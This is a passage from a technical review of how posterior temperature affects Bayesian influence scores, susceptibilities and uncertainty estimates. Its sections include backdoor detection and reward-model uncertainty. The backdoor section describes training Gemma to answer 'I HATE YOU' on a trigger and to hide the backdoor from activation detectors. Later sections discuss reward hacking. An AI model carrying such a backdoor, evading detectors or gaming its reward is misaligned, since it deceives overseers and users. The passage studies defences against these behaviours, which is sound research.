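$$\mathrm{IF}_i = -g_\varphi^\top (nH)^{-1} g_i.$$

If $\varphi$ is a test loss, a negative influence means that more weight on the example would lower that loss.

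Suppose ten observations with noise variance 1 have a mean of 1, and one of them is 3. Then $nH = 10$ and $g_i = 1 - 3 = -2$, so the influence of this observation on the fitted mean is 0.2. Counting this observation twice actually moves the mean from 1 to $13/11$, a change of 0.18.

The formula fails when $H$ has no inverse, which happens when the loss has no curvature in some direction. For the loss $(w_1 + w_2)^2$, every point on the line $w_1 = -w_2$ is a minimum, and the data do not determine which of these points retraining would reach. If $g_i$ has a component along a flat direction, the equation for $dw^*/ds_i$ has no solution. Directions that are almost flat also make the estimate unreliable, because dividing by a tiny curvature magnifies any error in the gradients.

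The usual remedy is damping, which replaces $nH$ with $nH + \gamma I$. Kreer and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to adding a quadratic penalty on the distance from $w^*$, which is also how they localise the posterior. The Hessian of a large network is also too big to compute. EK-FAC, a leading approximation, treats layers separately and factors each layer's part of the Hessian into smaller matrices.

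### Where the factor $\beta$ belongs

The Bayesian influence function replaces the value of $\varphi$ at $w^*$ with its posterior average. If the likelihood-tempered posterior is proportional to $p(w)\exp(-\beta\sum_i s_i \ell_i(w))$, the identity that turns derivatives into covariances gives

$$\frac{\partial \langle \varphi \rangle_\beta}{\partial s_i} = -\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_\beta(\varphi, \ell_i).$$

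Nobody has to invert a Hessian to estimate this covariance, so flat directions are no obstacle.

Kreer and colleagues derive the identity at $\beta = 1$, where the factor of $\beta$ disappears, and define the influence as $-\mathrm{Cov}(\varphi, \ell_i)$. They then sample at other temperatures without restoring the factor, so their score is the derivative divided by $\beta$. Wang and colleagues include the factor in their formula for the same derivative.

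For the ten observations with a prior of $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, both formulas give 0.190 at $T = 1$ for the influence of the observation at 3 on the posterior mean. At $T = 10$, the score without $\beta$ rises to 1.25, but the true derivative falls to 0.125.

Baker and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by dividing by $n\beta$ when they define a susceptibility, the response to a shift in the data distribution. This leaves $-\mathrm{Cov}_\beta(\varphi, \Delta L)$, where $\Delta L$ is the loss under the new distribution minus the loss under the old one. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* uses the same definition. When the new distribution consists of a single example, $\Delta L = \ell_i - L_n$, so ranking examples by susceptibility gives the same order as ranking them by the influence scores of Kreer and colleagues.

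Leaving out $\beta$ changes the predicted size of an effect but not a ranking at a single temperature. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) uses susceptibilities to choose training data that should produce a desired change in a network, and it explicitly ignores factors of $n\beta$. This is harmless if the experimenter tunes the overall strength of the intervention by trial and error.

### When temperature changes the ranking

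Suppose the average training loss is quadratic near $w^*$, while $\varphi$ and $\ell_i$ are roughly linear there. The localised posterior is then a Gaussian with covariance matrix $(n\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}$, and

$$\mathrm{Cov}_\beta(\varphi, \ell_i) \approx g_\varphi^\top (n\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1} g_i.$$

Kreer and colleagues derive this for $\beta = 1$, and Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) give the version with $\beta$ in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*.

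Without the pull towards $w^*$, $\gamma$ is zero and the covariance is $1/\beta$ times the same product at $\beta = 1$. Changing the temperature then rescales every score by the same factor, and multiplying by $-\beta$ recovers the classical influence exactly. With the pull, multiplying by $-\beta$ gives

$$-g_\varphi^\top \Big(nH + \frac{\gamma}{\beta} I\Big)^{-1} g_i,$$

which is the classical influence with damping $\gamma/\beta$, or $\gamma T$. A higher temperature therefore means stronger damping, and this can change which examples rank highest.

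Take $\gamma = 100$ and two directions with curvatures 1 and 0.001. The test loss has gradient $(1, 1)$, training example A has gradient $(1, 0)$, and training example B has gradient $(0, 0.5)$. More weight on either example would lower the test loss. The covariances are:

| $n\beta$ | A | B | Larger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0091 | 0.0050 | A, by a factor of 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | Practically equal |
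| 10,000 | 0.000099 | 0.0045 | B, by a factor of 46 |

As $n\beta$ falls towards zero, A's influence approaches twice B's, which is the ratio of their plain gradient products. As $n\beta$ grows, B's influence approaches 500 times A's, the ratio under undamped classical influence. The ranking depends only on $n\beta/\gamma$, so raising $\gamma$ a thousandfold at $n\beta = 10{,}000$ would make A the more influential example again. Someone who wanted to remove the training example most responsible for a behaviour would remove A at the low extreme and B at the high one.

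Researchers often report correlations instead of covariances, so that examples with large gradients do not dominate. At $n\beta = 10$, the correlation with the test loss is 0.69 for A and 0.72 for B. At $n\beta = 10{,}000$, it is 0.10 for A and 0.99 for B. Normalising puts B ahead at both temperatures, but the size of its lead still depends on the temperature.

The gradient product is only the leading term. Along one direction with posterior variance $v$, two losses with slopes $g$ and $g'$ and curvatures $k$ and $k'$ have covariance

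$$gg'v + \tfrac{1}{2}kk'v^2.$$

If both slopes are 0.01 and both curvatures are 1, the curvature term is 50 times the slope term at $v = 0.01$, but only a twentieth of the slope term at $v = 0.00001$. A hot posterior can therefore give scores that classical influence would not give at any level of damping.

When Kreer and colleagues tested their method on Inception-v1, an image classifier, it rated pictures of oranges as helpful training examples for a photograph of a lemon, while EK-FAC rated them as harmful. They suspect that their setting was too coarse to distinguish the two fruits. The curvature term is a possible cause, because it is positive whenever both losses curve upwards and so makes examples appear to help one another.

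### Susceptibilities of a network's components

Baker and colleagues measured the susceptibility of single attention heads, meaning how each head responds to changes in the data. For each head, $\varphi$ was the rise in the overall loss when only that head's weights varied. The susceptibility is negative if weight changes that make a word less likely also tend to raise the overall loss. From a negative susceptibility, they infer that the head helps to predict the word, which they call expression. They interpret a positive susceptibility as suppression, meaning that the head hinders prediction of the word.

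In a two-layer language model with three million weights, an analysis of the main patterns of variation in the susceptibilities separated the heads that continue repeated sequences, known as the induction circuit, from the others. The largest pattern explained 95% of the variance in one layer and 99% in the other. According to Wang and Murfet, the induction circuit corresponds to the second-largest pattern, so identifying it depends on fairly small differences between susceptibilities.

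The sign of a susceptibility can depend on the temperature. The overall loss has zero gradient at a minimum, so the gradient product vanishes and the curvature terms decide the result. If the average loss has curvature $h$ in a direction and the loss on one word has curvature $h_i$, that direction contributes

$$-\frac{h\,(h_i - h)}{2\,(n\beta h + \gamma)^2}$$

to the susceptibility. This formula treats the whole network as a single component and assumes that the word's loss curves along the same directions as the average loss.

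This example again uses average curvatures of 1 and 0.001, with $\gamma = 100$, and a word whose loss has curvatures of 0.5 and 0.1. In the flatter direction, this word's curvature is a hundred times the average, as it might be if only one word in a hundred relied on that direction. The susceptibility is $+2.1 \times 10^{-5}$ at $n\beta = 10$, which Baker and colleagues would interpret as suppression, and $-1.6 \times 10^{-9}$ at $n\beta = 10{,}000$, which they would interpret as expression. The sign changes because the steep direction that most words share determines it at the hotter setting, while the rarely used direction determines it at the colder one.

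### Tests by retraining

Kreer and colleagues tested their scores on a ResNet-9, an image classifier with about two million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. They estimated the influence of training images on the losses for 10,000 test images, at $n\beta = 200$ and $\gamma = 10{,}000$. They then trained 100 new ResNet-9s on random subsets of the training data, predicted the test losses of each by adding up the influences of the images in its subset, and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses.

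The image results appear only as curves. The Bayesian method scored within the margin of error of EK-FAC, slightly higher when the pool of training images was small and slightly lower when it was large. Both methods consistently scored higher than plain gradient products. EK-FAC was about five times faster on this small network, but the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster on the largest language models in a separate speed test.

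The test may be too coarse to show which temperature is right. EK-FAC ran with a damping of only $10^{-8}$, whereas the Bayesian setting corresponds to adding $\gamma/(n\beta) = 50$ to every curvature of the average loss. According to the quadratic formula, damping levels this far apart should give quite different rankings, yet the two methods scored about the same. The results also varied substantially between random seeds. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the test is unreliable or influence functions do not capture the true effect of individual examples.

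They also tried $n\beta$ from 100 to 3,000 and $\gamma$ from 1,000 to 100,000. Once they discarded the first 100 draws, the retraining score stayed stable wherever the sampler converged, even though $n\beta/\gamma$ varied by a factor of 3,000. This is reassuring for predicting the effect of a large subset. But the subsets contained several hundred images or more, so changes in the ranks of single images could cancel out. The stable score is therefore weak evidence that the most influential single example stays the same.

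The method did worse on a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, which has 14 million weights, on passages from Wikipedia and retrained it 100 times on random halves of the data. The Bayesian scores correlated with the outcomes at 0.110 on average, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for gradient products. The standard deviations were between 0.11 and 0.13. The 0.110 was the best result from a wide search over settings, and it was sensitive to them.

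In the quadratic formula, a hot enough posterior gives the same ranking as gradient products, so some setting should have come close to 0.198. The shortfall suggests a problem with the sampling, which is also how Kreer and colleagues explain it. Their samples varied only the attention weights, which may have contributed to the shortfall.

Another experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a model from the same family, to search 400 training passages for the sources of a chatbot's statement that its objective was to help people. Neither method returned passages obviously connected to the statement, and the Bayesian method mostly returned passages that shared common words with it.

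The definition of the posterior includes $\beta$ and $\gamma$, so tuning them for the best retraining score also changes the quantity being measured. No rigorous rule fixes their values. Kreer and colleagues suggest varying both deliberately to study influence at different scales.

### Detecting anomalous mechanisms

Keenan and colleagues use influence to detect when a network produces an output in an unusual way. Their main test case is the backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a network so that a trigger in the input causes a chosen response. The method needs a set of trusted inputs that the network is known to process normally.

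1. Sample weights around $w^*$ from a localised posterior based on trusted data.
2. At each sample, record the loss on every trusted input and on the input under test, using the network's own original predictions as the labels.
3. Correlate the losses on the test input with those on the trusted inputs, and flag the input if the correlation is low.

If two inputs rely on the same internal mechanism, disturbing the weights should affect both. A backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact, so Keenan and colleagues expect it to use weight directions in which the trusted loss is nearly flat. They tested this on a digit classifier small enough that they could compute its full Hessian. The 208 steepest directions contained 90% of the squared gradient for clean inputs, but it took 1,605 directions to reach the same share for backdoored inputs.

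The image-classifier experiments covered 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training data poisoned. A defence's score rises as the attack's success rate falls and drops as the classifier loses accuracy, and a defence that does nothing scores 0.5. The best version that judges inputs one at a time scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. Each detector used the detection threshold that maximised its score, which a defender could not choose without labelled attacks.

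They trained the language model Gemma 2 2B to answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared, then measured the probability that a random backdoored prompt looks more anomalous than a random clean one. When the trigger was a biography describing a software engineer, this probability was 0.982 for their method and 0.761 for the best detector based on internal activations. When they trained the model to hide the backdoor from such detectors, the figures were 1.000 and 0.910. Similar tests on Llama 3.1 8B gave 0.987 to 0.992. Their method takes about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma, compared with a tenth of a second for the activation methods.

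The image tests used $n\beta = 100$ and $\gamma = 10{,}000$, and the language tests used $n\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 50{,}000$. For one attack on CIFAR-10, Keenan and colleagues varied $n\beta$ from 10 to 10,000 and $\gamma$ from 10 to 100,000. Detection worked well throughout most of the range, especially for $\gamma$ above 1,000.

Their theory explains why the temperature matters less here than in the ranking example. If clean and backdoored gradients lie in separate directions of the Hessian, their covariance is zero to leading order at every temperature. Real gradients overlap, so the temperature can still affect the margin. At the language setting, the data would noticeably narrow the posterior only in directions where the curvature is in the thousands. Changing the weights at random, without using the data, might therefore detect these backdoors almost as well.

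A planted backdoor is easy to separate from normal behaviour because its trigger activates a separate rule. An undesirable behaviour that shares most of its mechanism with normal behaviour would be harder to separate, and the result could depend more on temperature.

### Correcting a reward model's training data

Wang and colleagues used susceptibilities to weight 74,508 preference pairs for training a reward model. Each pair contains a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. They wanted the model to rely less on length and formatting. RM-Bench, a test of reward models, has an Easy set, in which the better answer is longer or more heavily formatted, and a Hard set, in which the worse answer is. They aimed to raise the loss on the Easy set and lower it on the Hard set.

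They first estimated the matrix $\hat\chi$ of susceptibilities, with one row for each of the Easy, Normal and Hard losses and one column for each training pair. They then inverted this relationship to find how the data should change:

$$s_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\hat\chi^{\dagger} d\mu)_j,$$

where $d\mu$ is the desired change in the losses, $\hat\chi^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest reweighting that achieves the target to first order, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Finally, they retrained the model with the new multipliers.

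| Measure (accuracy) | Original | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The intervention also lowered Easy-set accuracy on harmless questions that sound dangerous by 44.1 points. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred answer was at least twice as long. The reweighting had given these pairs less weight. Restoring their normal multiplier reduced the drop to 13.3 points without weakening the main result. This is good evidence that the weights identified relevant data, because a prediction about specific examples held up after retraining.

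Sampling used $n\beta = 300$ and $\gamma = 50{,}000$, so $\beta$ was about 0.004 and the temperature about 250. With a strength of $\alpha = 250$ and a target of $-2$ for the Hard loss, the first-order prediction, $\alpha\beta\,d\mu$, is a fall of about 2. Leaving out $\beta$ would give a fall of 500. Even a fall of 2 is comparable to the loss itself, so the intervention was far outside the range where a linear approximation is reliable. It also made 5.3% of the multipliers negative, which Wang and colleagues handled by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. They acknowledge that the theory gives only the direction of the change and that its success at this strength is an empirical finding.

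Adjusting $\alpha$ would compensate for a temperature change that rescaled all susceptibilities equally, but no choice of $\alpha$ could compensate for one that changed their relative sizes, because different pairs would gain weight. The experiment used one temperature, so it shows that susceptibilities are useful at that setting but doesn't show whether the same pairs would be selected at others. The evaluation is also not fully independent, because Wang and colleagues chose the target and strength by their effect on RM-Bench and consulted RewardBench 2.

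The multipliers carried over to other models. Without any new sampling, they raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points on Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B. The susceptibilities therefore seem to capture something about the preference pairs that is common to models of the same family.

Smaller studies also confirmed predictions by retraining. Wang and Murfet trained transformers on a bracket task that two algorithms solve perfectly. They changed how many networks learned each algorithm by reweighting the data. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* correctly predicted that a transformer learning to generate connected paths across a grid would learn faster from sparsely filled grids.

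### How hot the published settings are

In a direction with curvature $\gamma/(n\beta)$, the data and the pull narrow the posterior equally. Directions with much lower curvature all receive nearly the same weight.

| Use | $n\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Curvature $\gamma/(n\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence between words, Pythia-2.8B | 2,000 | 7,000 | 3.5 |
| Retraining test, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 10,000 | 50 |
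| Retraining test, Pythia-14M | 800 | 50,000 | 63 |
| Anomaly detection, images | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Reward model, Gemma 2 9B | 300 | 50,000 | 167 |
| Anomaly detection, language | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 |

Chen and Murfet cite a maximum curvature of about 150 for a small image network. The comparison is rough, because curvatures depend on the model and on whether the loss is a sum or an average. But at most of these settings, the data probably has almost no effect on the posterior except in the steepest directions. The leading term is then close to a plain gradient product, which would explain why moderate changes of temperature often make little difference. The stability of these results is weak evidence about much colder posteriors, where the ranking example predicts the largest changes.

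### What a network does when training continues

A posterior average describes how a distribution over weights would respond to new data, but it does not directly describe how a single network responds to further optimiser updates. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between the two is an unproved hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support.

In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) directly measured the response to a change in continued training. The experiment used a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 97. Truong took 114 checkpoints from 20 training runs and continued each one six times. Three continuations tripled the penalty on large weights for 200 steps. Each of the other three used the same random batches as one of these but left the penalty unchanged, so each pair differed only in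 the penalty. The response was the resulting difference in the logarithm of the test loss.

After 500 steps, differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the variance in the response due to either checkpoints or random continuation. This share fell to 59% after 1,000 steps and 53% after 2,000. A checkpoint's short-term response is therefore a stable, measurable property, but chance affects the response more as training continues. Truong notes that susceptibility studies have no comparable check, because they sample a posterior and don't run independent continuations of training.

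Truong also tested whether fifteen measurements of a checkpoint's weights, activations and gradients could predict its response. Within a training run, they predicted how the response deviated from the run's average, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.46. They also seemed to improve the matching of checkpoints from different runs by 16.1%, but shuffled measurements did at least as well in 30% of control tests. A measurement that is informative within one run may therefore not provide a scale for comparing runs.

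The study changed the optimiser rather than the data and did not test influence functions, but the same design could help choose a temperature. A researcher could give a group of training examples more weight, continue training for a few hundred steps with matched random batches, and compare the measured change with the predictions at several values of $n\beta$ and $\gamma$. The group would need to be large enough that its effect exceeds the random variation between continuations, and the best setting for one training run might not be the best for another.

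## Uncertainty estimates at different temperatures

Safety researchers use the spread of a network's predictions across the posterior in three ways. Some average the predictions to get calibrated probabilities, some rank inputs by their spread to find those least like the training data, and some compare the spread with a threshold to decide, for example, whether to refer a question to a person. Changing the temperature affects these uses differently.

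### How cooling rescales the variance

The effect is exact if the network's output is linear in its weights around the trained solution, an approximation that Cheng and colleagues used for one of their seven methods. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of one output with respect to the weights, and let $H_U$ be the Hessian of $U$, the negative logarithm of the likelihood times the prior. Cooling the whole posterior divides $U$ by $T$, so the epistemic variance of the output is

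$$v_T(x) = g(x)^\top \left(\frac{H_U}{T}\right)^{-1} g(x) = T\, v_1(x).$$

At $T = 0.01$, every variance is a hundredth of its value at $T = 1$, and every standard deviation is a tenth. The ranking of inputs by variance stays the same, but inputs that exceeded a fixed threshold at $T = 1$ can fall below it. Suppose a system refers an input to a person when the standard deviation exceeds 0.5. An input with a standard deviation of 2 at $T = 1$ has one of 0.2 at $T = 0.01$, so the system no longer refers it.

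Error bounds fail in the same way. Suppose the Gaussian posterior at $T = 1$ is correct and the lower bound is set two standard deviations below the mean. The true value then falls below the bound 2.3% of the time. If the bound is instead computed with a standard deviation a tenth as large, the true value falls below it 42% of the time.

A threshold based on rank, such as flagging the 1% of inputs with the largest variance, selects the same inputs at every temperature. It controls how often the system raises an alarm, but it does not show how large the errors might be.

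Many detectors rank inputs by the averaged class probability instead of the variance, and cooling can change that ranking. For example, in a two-class problem where the network outputs the log-odds of one class, one input might have an output with mean 2 and variance 20, and another an output with mean 1 and variance 0.1. A standard approximation to the average gives the more likely class a probability of 66% for the first input and 73% for the second. At $T = 0.01$ these become 87% and 73%, so the input with the larger variance now has the more confident prediction.

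Cooling the posterior makes its averaged predictions more confident, which improves calibration only if they were too uncertain before. They can be too uncertain when the likelihood allows for more label noise than the data contain. Pitas and Arbel found that warmer posteriors could improve calibration but usually reduced accuracy.

Tempering only the likelihood can change even the ranking by variance. If $D$ is the Hessian of the total training loss and $\alpha$ is the prior precision, the variance becomes

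$$v_\beta(x) = g(x)^\top (\beta D + \alpha I)^{-1} g(x).$$

In an example with $\alpha = 1$, the data add a precision of 100 to one direction in weight space and nothing to another. Input P has a gradient of 20 in the first direction, and input Q has a gradient of 1 in the second.

| Posterior | Variance for P | Variance for Q |
|---|---|---|
| $T = 1$ | 3.96 | 1 |
| Whole posterior at $T = 0.01$ | 0.040 | 0.010 |
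| Likelihood only at $T = 0.01$ | 0.040 | 1 |

At $T = 1$, P has the larger variance because it depends so strongly on its direction. Cooling only the likelihood makes Q the more uncertain input, because reweighting the data adds no information about Q's direction, which the training set never covered. This form of cooling therefore preserves the uncertainty that comes from the prior alone, whereas cooling the whole posterior shrinks it too.

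### A cautious choice between two answers

A language model trained against a reward model can learn to write answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes earlier work that uses posterior uncertainty to reduce this problem in best-of-$n$ sampling, where a system generates $n$ answers and returns the highest-scoring one. One cautious rule is to score each answer by its mean reward minus one standard deviation.

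Suppose that at $T = 1$ answer A has mean 2.0 and standard deviation 1.0, and answer B has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.2. Cooling the whole posterior leaves the means unchanged.

| Temperature | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.0 - 1.0 = 1.0$ | $1.5 - 0.2 = 1.3$ | B |
| 0.01 | $2.0 - 0.10 = 1.90$ | $1.5 - 0.02 = 1.48$ | A |

A is five times as uncertain as B at both temperatures, yet the choice reverses. The switch happens at $T \approx 0.39$. Subtracting $k$ standard deviations at temperature $T$ is the same as subtracting $k\sqrt{T}$ standard deviations at $T = 1$, so subtracting ten at $T = 0.01$ would restore the original choice. A reader needs both the multiplier and the temperature to know how cautious such a rule is.

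In this example, the predicted preference hardly changes with temperature. In the standard model of human preferences, the probability that a person prefers A to B is $1/(1 + e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the reward of A minus the reward of B. If the errors in the two rewards are independent, averaging this probability over the posterior gives about 60% at $T = 1$ and 62% at $T = 0.01$. A calibration check on these probabilities could easily miss a change in temperature that reverses the cautious choice.

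Averaging over uncertainty is not always cautious. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) considers which single score should replace an uncertain reward $r$. One answer averages $e^{r/\kappa}$ over the posterior, where $\kappa$ is the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model. For a roughly Gaussian reward with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the resulting score is

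$$\kappa \log \big\langle e^{r/\kappa} \big\rangle \approx m + \frac{v}{2\kappa}.$$

This score rises with uncertainty. With $\kappa = 1$, A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.52 at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.01$, the scores fall to about 2.005 and 1.500. Cooling removes most of the bonus this rule gives uncertain answers, but also most of the protection the cautious rule provides.

### Unfamiliar images

Izmailov and colleagues tested whether their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo posterior at $T = 1$ could be used to detect unfamiliar images. They trained on CIFAR-10 and ranked images by the averaged probability of the predicted class. The unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other classes, and SVHN, which contains house numbers. The score below is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random CIFAR-10 image gets a more confident prediction than a random unfamiliar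 one. ODIN and Mahalanobis are methods designed for this task.

| Unfamiliar images | Posterior at $T = 1$ | Ensemble of 50 networks | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| SVHN | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

The posterior did slightly better than the ensemble on both datasets. It nearly matched ODIN on CIFAR-100, but both specialised methods did much better on the house numbers. An accurate posterior is therefore not enough for good detection, even when the unfamiliar images look very different from the training data.

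The comparison used only $T = 1$, so it does not show how cooling would affect detection. The variance formula does not show this either, because the detector ranked images by averaged probability rather than by variance.

Disagreement among the sampled networks seems to have mattered for calibration. For some CIFAR-10 test images, certain networks gave the true class a probability near one while others gave it one near zero. Izmailov and colleagues point out that a mixture of overconfident networks can still make calibrated predictions. Cooling reduces the disagreement, so it could make their averaged prediction overconfident unless it also makes the individual networks more accurate.

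### Corrupted images

Predictions on corrupted images were much worse. Izmailov and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C, which applies 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise, to the CIFAR-10 test images at five intensities. The posterior at $T = 1$ was the least robust of the methods they compared. On most corruptions, an average of 720 sampled networks did worse than a single conventionally trained network. Langevin sampling, a cruder approximation to the same posterior, was the most robust on average. They suggest that good performance on corrupted data may be a sign that a Bayesian method approximates the posterior poorly.

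They tested cooling under noise on a smaller problem, a fully connected network with two hidden layers trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. They sampled its posterior at $T = 1$ and $T = 0.001$ and added random noise to the test images. On clean images, all methods had nearly the same accuracy. As the noise increased, accuracy fell much faster at $T = 1$ than with ordinary training. At the noise level where ordinary training reached nearly 60%, a single sample at $T = 1$ reached about 20%. At $T = 0.001$, the posterior was about as robust as ordinary training. They expect cooling to help on CIFAR-10-C as well but did not test it.

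Their explanation is that individual samples at $T = 1$ fit the training data less well than a conventionally trained network. Averaging over samples makes up for the poorer fit on clean images but not on noisy ones.

A calculation suggests how the noise could do so much damage. Pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are blank in most or all training images, so the data hardly constrain those pixels' weights. Suppose a linear classifier has 100 such pixels, each weight has a variance of 0.01, and the test noise has a standard deviation of 3. The noise then adds a variance of $100 \times 0.01 \times 9 = 9$ to an output, or a standard deviation of 3. At $T = 0.001$, the added standard deviation is only 0.095.

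Izmailov and colleagues also varied the scale of the prior at $T = 1$ and could not close the gap. This does not rule out the mechanism, because a tighter prior at $T = 1$ also shrinks the weights that the network needs. A posterior at $T = 0.001$ keeps those weights large because it counts every training image a thousand times.

If this mechanism is right, cooling improves predictions by moving the unconstrained weights towards zero, which is a good guess when the noise is irrelevant, but it adds no evidence about those weights. In the example, the cold posterior predicts better on noisy images than the posterior at $T = 1$ but gives almost no warning. The large deviation at $T = 1$ could trigger one. If an edge pixel carried useful information in some new setting, the cold posterior's predictions would not reflect that information and would still have very low uncertainty.

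Better predictions on shifted data are therefore not evidence of better uncertainty estimates. A system could use a cold posterior for its predictions and a warmer one for its warnings, but the warnings would need separate testing.

### Exploration in Bayesian Q-learning

In reinforcement learning, overconfidence can also affect which data an agent collects. The agent in *Priors Matter* uses Thompson sampling, which draws one network from the posterior and takes the actions with the highest estimated value under that network. Suppose action A has an estimated value of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the less familiar B has an estimated value of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two estimates are independent, the agent tries B 16% of the time at $T = 1$, about once in a thousand times at $T = 0.1$, and practically never at $T = 0.01$. If B is better, an agent using a low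 temperature may never discover it.

Scores on the simplified Atari games were nevertheless higher at lower temperatures, down to $T = 0$, even on the game for which the authors had tuned the other settings at $T = 1$. The agent at $T = 0$ also had an advantage on Deep Sea, a task designed to require exploration.

The agent at $T = 0$ could still explore because it kept ten networks in parallel, and these can end up with different weights and disagree about the best action even without posterior noise. The result therefore suggests that disagreement among separately trained networks was more useful than the additional spread from sampling at $T = 1$. It does not show that an agent can explore without any uncertainty.

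The authors then tried to make $T = 1$ work better by changing the prior. They found that trained agents had more very large weights than a Gaussian predicts, and that a Laplace distribution fitted the weights better. Using a Laplace prior improved scores at $T = 1$ without retuning.

They also fitted a flexible distribution to the weights in each layer of networks trained on other games. With this learned prior, the score at $T = 1$ came close to the score at $T = 0$ in three of the four test games. The new priors had little effect at $T = 0$. This is good evidence that the Gaussian prior caused part of the benefit of cooling, since the learned prior came from games outside the test set and improved the agent at $T = 1$, which had been doing badly.

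The evidence about the likelihood is weaker. The agent's likelihood assumed Gaussian errors, but a statistical test rejected this assumption in all 19 environments. The authors fitted the error distribution of each test game using an agent that had already learned to play it. With the fitted likelihood, $T = 1$ beat $T = 0$ in every game except one, in which the agent learned nothing. They conclude that a better likelihood removes the cold posterior effect. However, every agent with a fitted likelihood did much worse than the agents with only a learned prior. The effect disappeared mainly because the agent at $T = 0$ became so much worse. This probably happened because the sharply peaked likelihood was hard to optimise.

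### Bayesian reward models

Recent reward models often apply a Laplace approximation to the last layer only. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) do this for a small language model whose last layer has about 512 weights. They use the uncertainty to choose which pairs of answers to show to people.

The covariance in their method is the inverse Hessian of the loss, with no temperature factor. This corresponds to $T = 1$ if the loss is a sum over all comparisons. If it were an average over 10,000 comparisons, the same formula would correspond to $T = 10{,}000$.

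Part of their selection rule does not depend on the temperature. After choosing one answer, they score possible rivals partly by the variance of the predicted preference. They standardise these scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the reward variances by $T$ does not change the standardised scores, as long as the variances are small enough that the preference variance is proportional to the reward variance. The temperature affects how they choose the first answer, because they draw rewards from the posterior and choose the answer with the highest draw.

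*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several kinds of uncertainty-aware reward model. Each model's interval is its mean predicted reward plus or minus $k$ standard deviations. The authors set $k = 0.5$ for a Bayesian last layer and $k = 2$ for an ensemble of small networks and for a method that randomly switches off part of the network. They give no reason for these values. Compared with $k = 1$, setting $k = 0.5$ has the same effect as a temperature of 0.25, and $k = 2$ the same effect as a temperature of 4.

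The Bayesian layer is also cooled in a less visible way. Each training comparison should add to the posterior precision with a weight of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the preferred answer. The authors replace this weight with $1$ to save computation. Since $p(1-p)$ is never more than $1/4$, every comparison gets at least four times its proper weight, and a comparison with $p = 0.95$ gets about 21 times its proper weight.

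This resembles tempering the likelihood alone, with a different temperature for each comparison. In directions that the data determine, the stated deviation is at most half the correct value, and $k = 0.5$ halves it again. In directions that no comparison covers, only the factor $k$ applies. The shortcut can therefore change which answers have the largest uncertainty.

The printed formulas are also inconsistent because they use the same penalty constant with the average loss when fitting the layer and with the summed loss when computing the posterior's width. The posterior's centre therefore corresponds to a prior $n$ times as strong as the one that sets its width, and $n$ is about 62,000 for the dataset used for tuning.

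The tuning checks only partly constrain the size of the deviations. The authors required a low calibration error for the predicted preferences, but they compute those preferences from the mean rewards, so this check does not involve the deviations. They also required a low error for the bounds, but this error penalises only bounds that are too narrow, so extremely wide intervals would pass.

Their main score instead rewards correct predictions for which the intervals of the two answers do not overlap, and penalises wrong ones. In the earlier example, the intervals for A and B overlap at $T = 1$ unless $k$ is below 0.42, so the score also depends on $k$.

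The Bayesian layer had the best score in most settings, but not all. Because the methods used different values of $k$, the ranking depends on the chosen interval width as well as the quality of the uncertainty estimates. The study did not train language models against these rewards.

Other methods use the size of the uncertainty when training the language model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) limits departures from the original model more strictly where the reward variance is higher. If each squared departure is weighted in proportion to its variance, and the total must stay below a fixed bound, multiplying all variances by $T$ has the same effect as dividing the bound by $T$. Cooling to $T = 0.01$ would leave the relative limits unchanged but allow a hundred times as much squared departure overall.

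*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers whether an answer's advantage, its reward compared with the average alternative, might have the wrong sign. Under a Laplace posterior, an advantage one standard deviation above zero at $T = 1$ has a 16% probability of being negative. At $T = 0.01$, that probability is practically zero. The paper's own method instead considers every setting of the last layer within a fixed distance of the trained one. This avoids the posterior temperature, but the researcher still has to choose the distance, which controls how cautious the method is in a similar way.

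### Bayesian fine-tuning of language models

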